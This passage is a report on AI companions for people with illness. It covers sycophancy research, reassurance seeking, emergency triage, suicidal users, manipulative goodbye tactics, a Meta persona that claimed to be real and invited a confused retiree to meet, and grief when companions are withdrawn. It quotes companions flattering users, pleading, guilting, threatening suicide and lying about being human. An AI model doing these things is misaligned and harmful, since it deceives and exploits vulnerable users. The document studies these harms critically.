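Chatbots should be more cautious with people who have ME/CFS. Kirsh, Chang and colleagues, also in *Book of Posters*, pooled 19 trials of physical activity and concluded that graded activity probably reduces fatigue and the setbacks that follow exertion, on average. They acknowledge that many people question its safety, and some people can get worse even when the average result is a benefit. A chatbot should therefore not decide when someone with ME/CFS increases their activity, even by a minute.

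## Warmth, reassurance and candour about symptoms

Before an AI coach helps someone with back pain become more active, it has to ask whether the pain is new. General companions have to ask too, because users often mention a symptom in the middle of a conversation about something else, late at night and hoping to hear that nothing is wrong. A companion can usually be both comforting and accurate, but when it can't, its training may lead it to favour comfort over accuracy.

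### Warmth, sycophancy and reassurance

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) define a model's warmth as how far its replies lead people to see it as well-meaning, friendly and trustworthy. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users, or tell them what they want to hear, even when this makes its replies less accurate or harms their interests. Reassurance means telling someone that what they fear isn't happening.

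Warmth, reassurance and candour can each occur without the other two. Suppose a man has a lump in his neck that a biopsy has shown to be a harmless cyst. He tells his AI companion that he is sure it is cancer.

| Reply | Warm | Sycophantic | Reassuring |
|---|---|---|---|
| "That's a lot to be frightened of on your own. What has today been like?" | Yes | No | No |
| "You are right. Biopsies miss things, and this is probably cancer." | No | Yes | No |
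| "It is a cyst. The biopsy found no cancer." | No | No | Yes |

The last reply is correct and may be all he needs the first time he asks, but it becomes less useful if he asks every night.

Researchers can also vary warmth and sycophancy separately. *FIGS* (2026) describes 50 pairs of replies with the same sympathetic opening and the same reasoning but different conclusions. In one pair, a parent asks whether it was wrong to stop grandparents who had refused flu jabs from holding a newborn. One reply advises the parent to apply the same rule to every relative, while the other simply agrees with the parent.

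A companion can seem kind without flattering people. Participants in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) rated replies that ranged from critical to extremely sycophantic. They found the critical replies least warm, but their warmth ratings did not keep rising as the replies became more sycophantic. The exception was conflict in personal relationships, where the most sycophantic replies seemed warmer again.

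### How reassurance can keep fear going

Health anxiety is a persistent fear of serious illness that goes beyond what the medical evidence supports. Psychologists think that reassurance can prolong it in the following way:

1. A woman feels a flutter in her chest and thinks that her heart is failing.
2. She asks someone whether it is dangerous.
3. They tell her it isn't, and her fear drops.
4. The relief makes her more likely to ask next time. She also doesn't find out whether the fear would have passed without an answer.
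5. A doubt returns, perhaps about whether she described the flutter properly, and she asks again.

For *Why Do People with OCD and Health Anxiety Seek Reassurance Excessively?*, Halldorsson and Salkovskis (2017) interviewed ten people with health anxiety and ten with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), in which unwanted thoughts drive people to repeat certain acts. Everyone with OCD said reassurance usually made them feel better, but only half of those with health anxiety said the same. In both groups the relief soon faded, and one woman thought of new questions as soon as she left the consulting room.

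People who have been seriously ill have good reason to ask about symptoms, but reassurance may not calm them for long either. Stark, Kiely and colleagues (2004), in *Reassurance and the anxious cancer patient*, studied 95 people in Leeds whose breast or testicular cancer was in remission. About a third had as much health anxiety as people receiving psychological treatment. Doctors gave some form of reassurance in 97% of the recorded consultations. Patients were less anxious straight afterwards, but their anxiety had returned to its earlier level by the next appointment.

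Among the most anxious patients, those whose doctors volunteered more remarks such as "things are going well" tended to be more anxious by the next appointment. Doctors did not volunteer more of these remarks to patients who arrived more anxious, so that cannot explain the link. But the researchers only observed the consultations, so they could not show that the remarks made patients more anxious.

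Refusing to reassure someone can also hurt. Halldorsson and Salkovskis' participants became more fearful when others withheld reassurance, and some with OCD felt angry or abandoned. Most kept asking or found someone else to ask.

The researchers suggest helping people to seek support instead of reassurance. Someone seeking reassurance wants proof that they are safe ("Is this lump cancer?"), while someone seeking support wants help coping with the fear ("I'm dreading Thursday's scan. Can we talk for a bit?"). This change may be hard, since seven of the ten participants with health anxiety could not recall ever seeking support for it.

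### An answerer that never tires

A husband who has answered the same question four times may sigh, and his wife may realise that she is asking too often. Zaboski, Sugino and King (2026), in *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders*, argue that such limits on reassurance can help people recover, because they have to stay uncertain long enough to learn that the feared event doesn't happen. A chatbot answers at once, sounds certain, addresses the exact fear and keeps answering however often it is asked. A sycophantic one may strengthen the fear, for example by listing unlikely ways to catch HIV from a door handle. Zaboski and colleagues note that nobody has yet tested whether reassurance from AI interferes with this learning.

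The direct evidence so far consists mainly of personal accounts. *Reassurance Robots* (Barkhuff, 2026) analysed 100 posts about AI from a Reddit forum on OCD. In 31, people described using AI as part of a compulsion, for instance to get reassurance or to confess. One person had stopped asking friends and started asking ChatGPT, and so thought their friends believed they had improved. Another said that reassurance from AI always got them out of a spiral. People who are struggling are probably more likely to post, so the sample can't show how common either experience is.

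Users may also take bluntness as proof that an answer is sincere. *Problematic Reliance on Generative AI in an Anxious Young Adult* (Armstrong, 2026) describes a woman in her mid-20s who told ChatGPT not to "sugarcoat" its answers and then asked whether it was "just saying that". She found its replies more credible when they began with a warning that they would be hard to read, but she kept asking. She mostly asked about emails, relationships and applications, not illness, and a single case cannot show that ChatGPT made her anxiety worse.

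A chatbot can also try to interrupt the cycle. *Can I Trust My Body?* (Pan, Hui and Prpa, 2026) examines three years in which Dongyijie Pan, who has panic disorder, used ChatGPT. He recorded 43 episodes of panic-like symptoms and used ChatGPT in 31 of them. In one, he sent it a blood pressure reading and asked whether he was safe. It reassured him, and he measured again. When he reported that the reading was "finally" 125/79, ChatGPT pointed out that he was waiting for a number to let him feel safe, and asked him to stop. He then admitted measuring it more than 30 times in half an hour. ChatGPT told him to stop and to follow his doctor's advice about when to measure in future.

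The conversation ends there, so it doesn't show whether he stopped. Pan classified all 792 replies himself, and counted 97 as mainly attempts to interrupt checking and 114 as mainly reassurance. Over the three years he became less afraid of familiar symptoms, but he was also receiving medication and counselling.

Barkhuff suggests chatbots could stop answering questions that users ask repeatedly. The interviews with patients suggest that many would turn to another source if they met a flat refusal, and opening another chatbot takes only seconds. A companion could instead answer the question properly once, say that nothing has changed if the user asks again, and offer company while the fear passes. It should still answer if the user reports something new.

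### What warmth training does to accuracy

Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether making a model warmer makes it less accurate. They took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite them in a warmer style without changing the content. They then trained five models on the rewritten replies: GPT-4o, two sizes of Meta's Llama, Mistral-Small and Qwen-32b. The original and warm versions of each model answered the same questions about general knowledge, common myths, conspiracy theories and medicine.

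The warm models gave wrong answers more often, by 7.4 percentage points on average and 8.6 points on the medical questions. The average gap widened to 11.9 points when users expressed sadness and to 11 points when they stated a false belief. Anger and happiness made no clear difference. The paper's abstract mentions increases of 10 to 30 points, well above most of these averages.

The Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), a web summary of the study, reports that most models reject the myth that coughing can stop a heart attack, but one trained to be warm agreed with it.

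Any retraining can damage a model, so the team also trained three of the models on replies in a cold, direct style. These did about as well as the originals, and sometimes better, which suggests that warmth, rather than retraining itself, caused the problem. The warm models did about as well as the originals on most tests of general ability, and they refused harmful requests at similar rates. A company that relied on such tests could miss the problem.

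Instructing a model to be warm, without retraining it, had smaller and less consistent effects. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) also reports mixed results from instructions. When GPT-4o-mini was told to be warm all the time, its accuracy on general knowledge fell from 73% to 62%, but it did best on the same test when told to show empathy selectively. Constant warmth improved a Llama model's mathematics but lowered its score on medical reasoning from 43% to 22%. Even with the best instructions, GPT-4o-mini was sycophantic in 89% of cases and Llama in 77%.

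Giving a companion a personality does not necessarily make it more sycophantic. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) tested 13 models playing different characters. In nine of them, more agreeable characters were more sycophantic, but most of the models were less sycophantic with a character than without one.

Most of the models in these experiments date from 2024 or 2025, so the figures may not describe the companions people use now. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training models on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as a skilled therapist's replies. It is still unknown whether that would preserve both warmth and accuracy.

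### Agreement, trust and return visits

Users may not notice that a companion is misleading them if they like that it agrees with them. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama, on 2,000 Reddit posts in which other users had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

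The team then had 800 US adults talk to an AI for eight rounds about a real quarrel from their own lives. Some talked to a sycophantic version and others to one that disapproved of what they had done. Those given the sycophantic version ended up more convinced that they had been right and less willing to make amends. They also trusted the AI more and rated their likelihood of using it again 13% higher.

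In another experiment, 804 people read replies in either a warm, human-like style or a neutral, machine-like one. The style did not change how much sycophancy affected their judgement, so a cooler tone would probably not make a sycophantic companion safer.

Cheng and colleagues provide weaker evidence about dependence than their title suggests. After a single exchange, they asked people whether they would come back, but did not follow them to see whether they became dependent. They also had no neutral AI for comparison, so some of the difference may come from people's dislike of criticism.

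None of the experiments recruited people because they were ill, but illness gives people many reasons to quarrel. If a man's wife asks him not to discuss his back pain at dinner, a companion AI that calls her heartless may win his trust but make it harder for him to talk to her.

### Missed emergencies and needless hospital visits

A chatbot can take a symptom too lightly, telling someone having a heart attack to rest, or too seriously, sending someone with a pulled muscle to hospital. Reducing one kind of mistake often increases the other.

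Suppose 1,000 people tell a chatbot about chest pain, and 50 of them need an ambulance. A cautious chatbot might send 49 of the 50 to hospital, along with 500 people who don't need to go. A less cautious one might send only 100 people needlessly but miss six emergencies. A single accuracy figure is a poor measure of safety, because a chatbot that told everyone to stay at home would be right 95% of the time and miss all 50 emergencies.

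Missing an emergency is usually worse than sending someone to hospital needlessly, but needless trips can also harm people who are already ill. A day in a waiting room may exhaust someone with ME/CFS for a week, or expose someone having chemotherapy to infection. People may also stop listening to a companion that recommends hospital every time they mention a symptom.

Cautious answers can frighten people too. *Position* (2025), a paper on the dangers of overcautious health advice, cites a study in which people with high health anxiety felt more anxious after checking symptoms online, while those with low health anxiety felt relieved. A warning that helps one user could lead another to spend the night checking symptoms.

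In a trial published in *Nature Medicine*, members of the public used chatbots to work out what to do about medical problems. They identified the problem about a third of the time and chose the right course of action about 45% of the time, according to Daily Sabah's *AI chatbots no better than traditional sources for health advice*. A control group using search engines did about as well. Chatbots score very highly on medical exams, but participants often left out important information, and some misunderstood or ignored the chatbots' advice.

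The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since phased out its model used in the trial. OpenAI says its current models answer health questions significantly better, and many of its new models make far fewer errors in potentially urgent situations. But better medical knowledge solves only part of the problem. If a man doesn't mention that his chest hurts only when he climbs stairs, the chatbot needs to ask when it hurts. A companion that remembers his history may have an advantage, provided it doesn't assume that today's pain is the same as last month's.

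Longer conversations give a chatbot more chances to notice that a user's condition has changed. In another of Pan's episodes, he wrote that he felt he was going to die and that even slight movement made his heart race. ChatGPT first suggested a breathing exercise. When he said he couldn't control his breathing and his heart rate was still rising, it told him that a chat could not rule out other causes. After he reported raised blood pressure and feeling faint when he stood, it advised him to contact someone and seek emergency care.

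He took his prescribed rescue medication and did not go to hospital. Only two of his 43 episodes led to emergency care. His records show why a safety check has to continue after the first answer, although one person's records cannot show how often ChatGPT gives the right advice.

### Suicidal thoughts in people who are ill or in pain

In a 2006 review, the psychologists Nicole Tang and Catherine Crane found that people with chronic pain were at least twice as likely to die by suicide as people without it. About one in five of those in pain had had suicidal thoughts. Designers of companion AI for people in pain should therefore expect some users to mention such thoughts.

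Pan and colleagues cite a test in which major chatbots consistently refused to answer the most dangerous questions about suicide and answered the least dangerous ones, but were inconsistent with those in between. Much of what ill people say probably falls in between. "I can't do another year of this" could mean that someone wants a different treatment, or that they plan to kill themselves. "I hope I don't wake up tomorrow" may mean that a dying woman is ready for death, or that she despairs about pain her doctors could still relieve.

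Warmth may make a model more likely to agree with someone who believes he is a burden, even if the model refuses to describe methods of suicide. A man who writes "My family would be better off without me" is expressing sadness along with a belief that is very probably false. Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models made more mistakes in response to both. The study's questions had factual answers and did not concern suicide, so the results are only a reason to test for this problem.

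Some laws now require companion services to refer people at risk to crisis help. A phone number can save a life, but offered on its own it can also feel like rejection. The man may have taken weeks to tell anyone this, and he gets the same message as everyone else, and then the conversation stops. He may learn not to mention it again, and if he chose an AI companion because he was afraid of burdening people, he may conclude that he has burdened the AI as well.

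A better reply would begin by acknowledging what he said, for example, "I'm glad you told me. It sounds as if the pain has worn you down." The companion should then ask directly whether he is thinking of killing himself. Researchers have generally found that asking does not put the idea into people's heads. If he says yes, it should ask whether he has a plan and the means, which for someone in pain may be the tablets beside the bed.

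If a suicidal user may act soon, the companion should urge them to call emergency services and get someone to stay with them. Otherwise, it can give them a crisis line's number, explain what will happen when they call, and help them decide what to say first. It can keep talking to them until they reach someone. It should not promise to keep the conversation secret, or say it has sent help when it hasn't.

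### New chest pain in an anxious user

A 48-year-old woman with health anxiety has asked her AI companion about chest pain on dozens of nights. Her doctor tested her heart in spring and found nothing wrong. If she writes tonight, "It's only my anxiety again, isn't it?", an agreeable companion would say yes.

The companion should first ask what is different tonight. If the pain feels heavy or tight, has lasted more than a few minutes, has spread to her arm or jaw, or comes with sweating or breathlessness, it should tell her to call an ambulance now. Panic can cause some of these symptoms, but a chatbot cannot tell panic from a heart attack, and she could be having one even if she has a history of anxiety. The message should be short. During one attack, Pan could read ChatGPT's breathing instructions but could not follow them.

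If it is the same brief twinge her doctor investigated, the companion can say so once and tell her which changes would need urgent help. If she asks again ten minutes later and nothing has changed, it could say, "I don't think another answer from me would help for long, but I can stay with you while this passes." She and her doctor could agree in advance on what counts as a change, so she doesn't have to work it out at midnight.

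### A cancer patient who wants no statistics

A woman whose bowel cancer has spread to her liver tells her companion, "No survival rates, please. I just want to feel all right tonight." The companion can do as she asks and talk with her about something else, such as her sister's wedding. Leaving out the figures is still honest, as long as the companion tells her nothing false.

Chatbots may give advice even when someone has asked only for company. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) includes a test in which a teacher has found a lump near her collarbone and already has an appointment. She says that reassurance works for about twelve minutes, and asks for company instead of solutions. AI judges scored GPT-4.1 at 9.0 for restraint in giving advice, and the newer GPT-5 at only 4.5. This is only one scenario, but it suggests that newer models aren't always better at keeping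 someone company.

The woman with bowel cancer might then ask, "I'm going to beat this, aren't I?" If the companion says "Of course you are", it is telling her something it doesn't know. It could say, "I don't know, and I can hear how much you want to beat it. Do you want to talk about that, or shall we go back to the wedding?" This reply lets her choose what to talk about and doesn't use her question as an excuse to bring up statistics.

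The companion should raise something unwelcome in two situations. If she mentions a fever during chemotherapy, it should tell her to ring her cancer team's emergency number immediately, because an infection can become dangerous within hours. If she is about to make a major decision that depends on her being cured, such as turning down palliative care, it should ask whether she has discussed it with her oncologist, who can explain what matters without numbers if she still doesn't want them.

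### A request to stop a prescribed medicine

A 57-year-old man who takes pregabalin for nerve pain tells a companion AI that the drug does nothing except make his head foggy, that he is stopping tonight, and that he needs someone to back him up. Replying "You know your body best" would please him but could harm him, because stopping pregabalin suddenly can cause insomnia, sweating and anxiety, and occasionally seizures.

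Telling him to keep taking his tablets as prescribed might not work either, because he may stop anyway and not mention it again. The companion can agree that the fog is a good reason to review the medicine, and say that he has the right to stop but that stopping gradually is safer. It should not work out a schedule for him, since that depends on his dose, how well his kidneys work and whatever else he takes. A pharmacist or an out-of-hours medical line can tell him what to do about tonight's dose.

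Some reactions to medication can't wait for a review. If the user's face is swelling, his breathing is slow, or he is so drowsy that he is hard to wake, he or someone with him should call for emergency help. The danger is greater if he has also taken an opioid or been drinking. If he says that he is "done with all of it", the companion should ask what he means, because he may be thinking about suicide and not only about stopping the tablets.

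If none of this applies, the companion can help him write to his doctor. He might say when the fog began, that he has twice missed his bus stop because of it, and that his pain is no better than it was in June. The next day, the companion can ask whether he managed to speak to the pharmacist.

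## Companions that present themselves as needing the user

Attachment-seeking behaviour is anything a companion does to make users feel that it needs them or that they owe it their company. This includes claiming to be lonely or to need the user, resisting goodbyes, saying that nobody else understands the user, and discouraging other relationships. For example, a companion can check in on a man by asking whether he managed to speak to the pharmacist yesterday, but if it adds that it has been lonely all day without him, it is asking him to look after it.

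### Professed need, warmth and memory

A companion can be warm, remember things and check in without seeking attachment. "I hope tomorrow's scan goes well" is warm, and "You said last time that the waiting room was the worst part" draws on memory. Neither makes the user responsible for the companion, but "I couldn't bear it if you got bad news, you're all I have" does. One test is whether a message makes it harder for the user to leave or to spend time with someone else.

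Follow-up questions are a borderline case. Chen and Hiniker (2026) found in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* that companions ended nearly every message with one, which they regard as coaxing. But a companion also has to ask questions to find out whether a pain is new. A question about something the user has raised is ordinary conversation unless she has already said goodnight, when it becomes a way of keeping her there.

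Invented experiences are also hard to classify. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants, who is autistic, had a companion that claimed it was autistic too and that its family had hated it. He said this helped his mental health and was worth the $40 he paid. A companion that claimed to have arthritis might comfort a user with arthritis in the same way, but she might also start to worry about its bad days.

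### What companions say when users try to leave

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied how companion apps reply when users say goodbye. They first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots, and found that users did so in 11.5% of 20,810 conversations on Flourish, a wellness companion, and in more than half of the longest conversations they examined. An app can therefore often detect when an engaged user is about to leave.

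The researchers then tested six apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". Two of the researchers classified the 200 replies from each app. They judged 59% of PolyBuzz's replies manipulative, 57% of Talkie's, 31% of Replika's, 26.5% of Character.AI's and 13.5% of Chai's. These five apps averaged 37.4%. The sixth, Flourish, produced no manipulative replies. Software sent all 1,200 goodbyes, although the paper's abstract describes them as "real".

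The team tested whether such replies work by having 1,161 US adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Each person received one of six replies at random and could stay for up to ten more minutes. In a later experiment, 1,137 people read the same exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Average time people stayed | Wish to stop using the app (0 to 100) |
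|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | None | 16 seconds | 46 |
| Hints that it has something more to say | 16% | 98 seconds | 43 |
| Pretends to hold the user back physically | 13% | 63 seconds | 74 |
| Presses the user to answer a question | 20% | 55 seconds | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving too soon | 34% | 43 seconds | 48 |
| Says it needs the user or will suffer | 21% | 42 seconds | 70 |

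The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies combined tactics. Another 3% ignored the goodbye, which the experiments did not test.

According to the abstract, manipulation increased engagement by up to 14 times. This evidently refers to the number of messages, since the longest average stay was only about six times the shortest. Even that longest average was under two minutes. A delay that short matters little if it happens once, but it matters more to someone who needs sleep and gets a manipulative reply every night.

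Curiosity explained much of the hint's effect, while other tactics made people angry enough to answer back. People did not stay for enjoyment. In three-quarters of the 250 continued conversations that the researchers read, the person repeated that they wanted to leave. Many did so politely, including one who assured the chatbot that it had been "more than enough" after it said it feared being left alone.

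Of the five tactics, professing need kept people for the shortest time, and it put many of them off. But these participants had talked to the chatbot for only 15 minutes. As the researchers expected, guilt did not explain why anyone stayed, since people mostly feel guilty towards those they are already close to. Someone who has talked to a companion every night for a year might find the same plea much harder to ignore.

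### Sixteen young adults and their AI partners

Chen and Hiniker studied longer relationships by interviewing 16 people from seven countries who had been in a romantic relationship with an AI when they were 18 to 25. Thirteen of them also shared excerpts from their chats.

One woman's companion repeatedly asked whether she really loved it, and responded with disbelief when she swore that she did. A man told his companion that he was tired of studying, and it replied that it now wondered whether he would stop talking to it when his life improved. He stopped talking about his tiredness and asked what was worrying it. A companion that did this to a patient could turn a conversation about a bad night into one about its own feelings.

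Some companions acted as if they resented other people in the user's life. When one participant visited her boyfriend, her companion sent phone notifications asking why she was with him. When another participant tried to leave a companion that had insulted her and told her what to wear, it threatened to kill itself. This left her afraid to try another AI relationship.

Claims to be always available can be subtler. When one woman said she wanted to go out and meet people, her companion agreed that she should, then added, "But until then, you always have me." Encouraging her to go out is good advice, and the reassurance could comfort someone who is housebound. But if the companion says this every time she mentions other people, it may make staying in easier.

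The researchers recruited these participants online, partly by contacting people who had posted about their relationships, and none took part because they were ill. The study shows what companions can do, but not how often they do it. Chen and Hiniker recommend that companions accept a break-up gracefully and match the user's level of intimacy instead of always trying to increase it.

### Why companies and users keep it going

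Most companion apps earn money from advertising, subscriptions or extra purchases, so they gain when people stay longer. One participant's AI boyfriend blocked her during arguments. Winning him back used up her free messages, and she then had to pay for more.

Fear of losing customers may deter only the crudest tactics. In De Freitas and colleagues' experiments, hinting at something unsaid kept people talking longest, yet it made them no more likely to want to quit than a neutral goodbye did. A company that tested replies and kept those that prolonged conversations, while watching for cancellations, would probably end up using such hints.

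*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) takes Flourish's clean record as a sign that manipulative goodbyes are a design choice. The record shows that a companion can do without them, but not that the other companies set out to include them. A language model playing a jealous lover may produce jealous lines without anyone at the company telling it to. The companion that threatened suicide, for example, was playing a mentally ill character from a book, and another user had created it. A company is still responsible for checking what its characters say to people who try to leave.

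De Freitas theorizes that people might find it hard to leave a companion that says it needs them because it engages two urges. Psychologists distinguish the urge to seek comfort when distressed from the urge to comfort others in distress. When a companion comforts its user and then seems hurt, leaving means losing a source of comfort and abandoning someone who appears to need help. He suggests that older people who have lost family or pets may be especially susceptible because they have fewer outlets for care.

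The same may be true of people whom illness has made inactive. A retired nurse with severe arthritis might have spent 40 years looking after patients, children and a dying husband, and now other people wash her hair and carry her shopping. She may miss having someone depend on her. A companion that says it has had a horrible day offers her the role of carer again, at any hour and with no physical effort.

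This is plausible but unproven. De Freitas derives two testable predictions. The first is that pleas will work better on users whom an experiment has made more attached. The second is that people who feel responsible for a companion will see less of other people, even after accounting for how much comfort they get from it.

### Whether caring for something helps

Someone might answer that the nurse is better off. If being needed lifts her mood and gives her a reason to get up, it may not matter that the need is pretend.

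Some evidence suggests that responsibility is good for people who have lost most of it. In 1976 the psychologists Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin gave residents on one floor of a nursing home a plant to look after and encouraged them to make their own decisions. Residents on another floor got a plant that the nurses watered, and were told that the staff would take care of them. Three weeks later the first group was happier and more active. But the experiment changed responsibility and choice together, so the plant may have contributed little. Differences between the floors could also have affected the result.

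Even if caring for a plant does help, caring for a companion that says it needs the user is different. Watering a plant is finished in two minutes, but the woman whose companion doubted her love could never satisfy it. A plant also doesn't object when its owner goes out. The nurse's care keeps her plant alive, but her care for a companion relieves no suffering if, as seems likely, the companion has none. If she later realises this, she may feel foolish as well as lonely.

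A game in which she looks after a virtual cat avoids most of these problems, provided she knows it is a game and the cat comes to no harm if she spends a week in hospital. A companion could also help her find people who need what she knows. The callers in the Hong Kong telephone trial were lonely themselves, and a former nurse could do similar work from home on days when she is well enough. If she would rather help the companion, it can ask her advice on a real question, such as how to explain a dressing change clearly, without pretending that it will suffer if she doesn't answer.

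### The retiree who went to meet a chatbot

A companion's false claims can be dangerous for someone who is confused. *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York*, a Reuters investigation (Horwitz, 2025), tells the story of Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old former chef in New Jersey. He had suffered a stroke in 2017, had recently got lost in his neighbourhood and was waiting for a dementia screening. Facebook was his main social outlet besides his wife and children.

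On Facebook Messenger he began talking to "Big sis Billie", a persona Meta had created. He told it he had had a stroke and was confused. It said it had feelings for him beyond sisterly love, and when he suggested they wait until they had met, it proposed a meeting. He asked repeatedly whether it was real. It said it was, and gave him an address in New York and a door code.

On 25 March 2025 his wife tried to talk him out of the trip and hid his phone, and his son called the police. That evening he set off for the station with a suitcase. He fell near a car park, injured his head and neck, and died three days later. Meta declined to comment on his death.

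The transcript shows several points at which a different reply might have kept him at home, although a fall is partly chance and one death cannot show how often chatbots endanger people with cognitive impairment. His daughter thought he would probably not have believed a woman was waiting for him if the chatbot had not said it was real. Horwitz also obtained Meta's internal standards for chatbot behaviour, which ran to more than 200 pages and did not restrict bots from claiming to be real people or proposing to meet users. The persona was still doing both four months after the death.

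Developers could test for this by having simulated users send garbled messages, mention a stroke and ask whether the companion is a person. The companion should always answer that it is not, even in the middle of a role-play, and it should never invite a user to meet it in person.

### When a companion changes or disappears

Some users grieve when a company alters or withdraws their companion. In February 2023, Replika removed erotic role-play without warning. De Freitas describes an analysis of Reddit posts that found users expressed more sadness and poorer mental health afterwards. OpenAI's replacement of GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025 provoked a milder backlash. Of everything one survey asked about, including other technologies, Replika users expected to mourn only a pet more than their companion.

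*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists 30 such changes on 19 platforms between February 2023 and May 2026. The changes include shutdowns, new models, shorter chat histories and bans on certain topics. For 19 of them, the researchers used software to classify 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments from 90 days before each change to 14 days after it. They also tracked three unrelated forums to allow for wider trends.

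After a typical change, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by 10%, and the odds that it expressed suicidal thoughts rose by 11.5%. If 2 in 100 posts had expressed suicidal thoughts before, about 2.2 in 100 would afterwards. The estimate for suicidal thoughts is uncertain enough that there may have been no change. Suicidal thoughts and loneliness rose more sharply after changes that removed something the relationship depended on, such as a particular model or intimate conversation.

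These results concern forums, not individuals, and different people may post during an angry week. The software can also misread someone who writes that losing a chatbot "killed" them. The researchers mostly chose changes that had already caused complaints, which probably makes the average reaction look stronger.

Loneliness rose less after such a loss when the company offered practical help, such as a copy of past conversations or continued access to the old model, but only eight of the 30 changes came with any. Advance notice made no clear difference to the immediate reaction, though depressive language increased more over the next two weeks when notice was inadequate. Do and colleagues also cite an experiment in which warning people before an immersive AI conversation ended reduced their sense of loss, especially if they were strongly attached.

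Warning users before a companion app shuts down may not be enough. Soulmate gave its users about a week's notice, but in a study of 58 of them, many described the loss as a death and tried to recreate their companion on another platform. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), which examined five Reddit communities, recommends giving users a clear ending instead of leaving them unsure whether the companion might return. It reports that no major platform had deliberately designed such an ending.

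Patients who lose a companion may also lose the health history they have shared with it. A woman with lupus may have spent two years telling a companion which symptoms come before a flare, and explaining them again to a new one would be exhausting. Her export should include a short summary that she can check and show to a nurse, as well as the thousands of lines of chat.

Before retiring a version of its companion, a company could give a user two months' notice, keep the old version running in the meantime, and help her list what she uses it for. She might decide to keep her symptom diary in a notebook, ask a patient group about bad nights, and try another companion for idle conversation. She could choose when to have a last talk, and the companion should not plead or act out its own death.

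Losing companionship can harm older people even when the companion was human. In a study from the 1970s, retirement home residents did better when they could control or predict visits from students. Richard Schulz and Barbara Hanusa later found that the residents who had done better declined after the visits stopped. The groups were small, but the result is a reason to plan how any companionship programme will end before it starts.

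### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI has treated emotional reliance as a separate safety problem since October 2025. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, a report on the model's safety tests, describes a set of conversations used to check whether ChatGPT encourages unhealthy dependence or attachment. Another language model grades each reply, and the score is the share of replies that don't break OpenAI's policies.

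DIGIT, a technology news site, reports OpenAI's estimate from the same month that about 0.15% of weekly users, or 1,500 in every million, showed signs of emotional attachment or reliance. The estimate depends on what OpenAI's software counts as a sign, and it does not show how many of these people were harmed.

According to Digital Watch's *Stronger safeguards arrive with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 release*, OpenAI said its December 2025 model scored higher on emotional reliance than earlier ones. OpenAI also used simulated users in mental health tests of the new default ChatGPT models described in its *GPT-5.6* (2026). Because simulated users can respond to the model, such tests can show whether its replies get worse as a conversation goes on. But simulated users do not become dependent, and dependence may develop over months in which every reply looks harmless.

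Under the constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026, Claude may give emotional support to someone who relies on it for that, while showing that it cares about the person having other good sources of support. Reliance is acceptable under the constitution if the person would endorse it on reflection. This is a sensible standard for the woman who talks to a companion from her bed for five hours a day, because the hours alone don't make her reliance unacceptable. It is harder to apply at 3 a.m., when a person in pain may want something they would regret in the morning. The model also needs to know what the person would endorse, and it may have to ask.

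### Notices, time limits and sudden coldness

Regulators and companies sometimes try to prevent dependence by repeatedly telling users that they are talking to an AI. Such notices are much better suited to correcting a false belief than to weakening an attachment.

Wongbandue's conversation began with a notice that AI had generated the messages, but the chatbot's first few replies pushed it off the screen. The letters "AI" also appeared in small type under the persona's name, near a blue tick that Meta uses to mark authentic profiles. New York now requires a notice at the start and at least every three hours. His whole conversation was only about a thousand words long, so he might never have reached the second notice. A truthful answer when he asked would probably have helped him more than either notice.

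Most users already know what they are talking to. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants said that he and his companion both knew it was virtual, but he still felt that it existed. Another felt less lonely on a trip after her companion described eating at a local restaurant, although she knew it had invented the story. Repeatedly telling such people that the companion is an AI may not weaken their attachment, and an isolated woman who is told this while talking about her husband's death might hear it as a reminder that nobody is there. The companion could say that it is an AI at the start, answer honestly whenever she asks, and tell her again if she seems to have forgotten.

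Evidence on time limits is also thin. Character.AI restricted users under 18 to two hours of conversation a day in late 2025 before ending their open-ended chats altogether. Do and colleagues include this among the changes they list, but do not estimate the effect of time limits separately. A fixed limit would treat a man who stays up until four every night the same as a woman who keeps a companion on while she knits. It could also cut someone off during a flare. A limit that the user sets on a good day, and can extend once without giving a reason, seems less likely to do harm.

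Abrupt changes of tone carry a similar risk. ChatGPT began moving some emotionally distressed users to a different model mid-conversation, and some complained about the interruption and about losing the model they preferred. The new model may handle a crisis better, but a patient who has just admitted that she can't cope may take a suddenly formal reply to mean that she has said something wrong. The companion should tell her what has changed and why, and keep speaking to her kindly.

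A companion can encourage someone to rely on it less without becoming colder. When a user says she won't be around much because her sister is coming to stay, it can say, "That sounds lovely. I hope you two have a good week," and send no messages until she comes back.

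## When a companion for patients becomes a medical device

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices. A company can sell an AI companion in the United States without first showing the FDA that it is safe, even if the companion pleads with users who try to leave. But if the company advertises the same software as a treatment for back pain, it normally needs the FDA's permission.

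### Intended use

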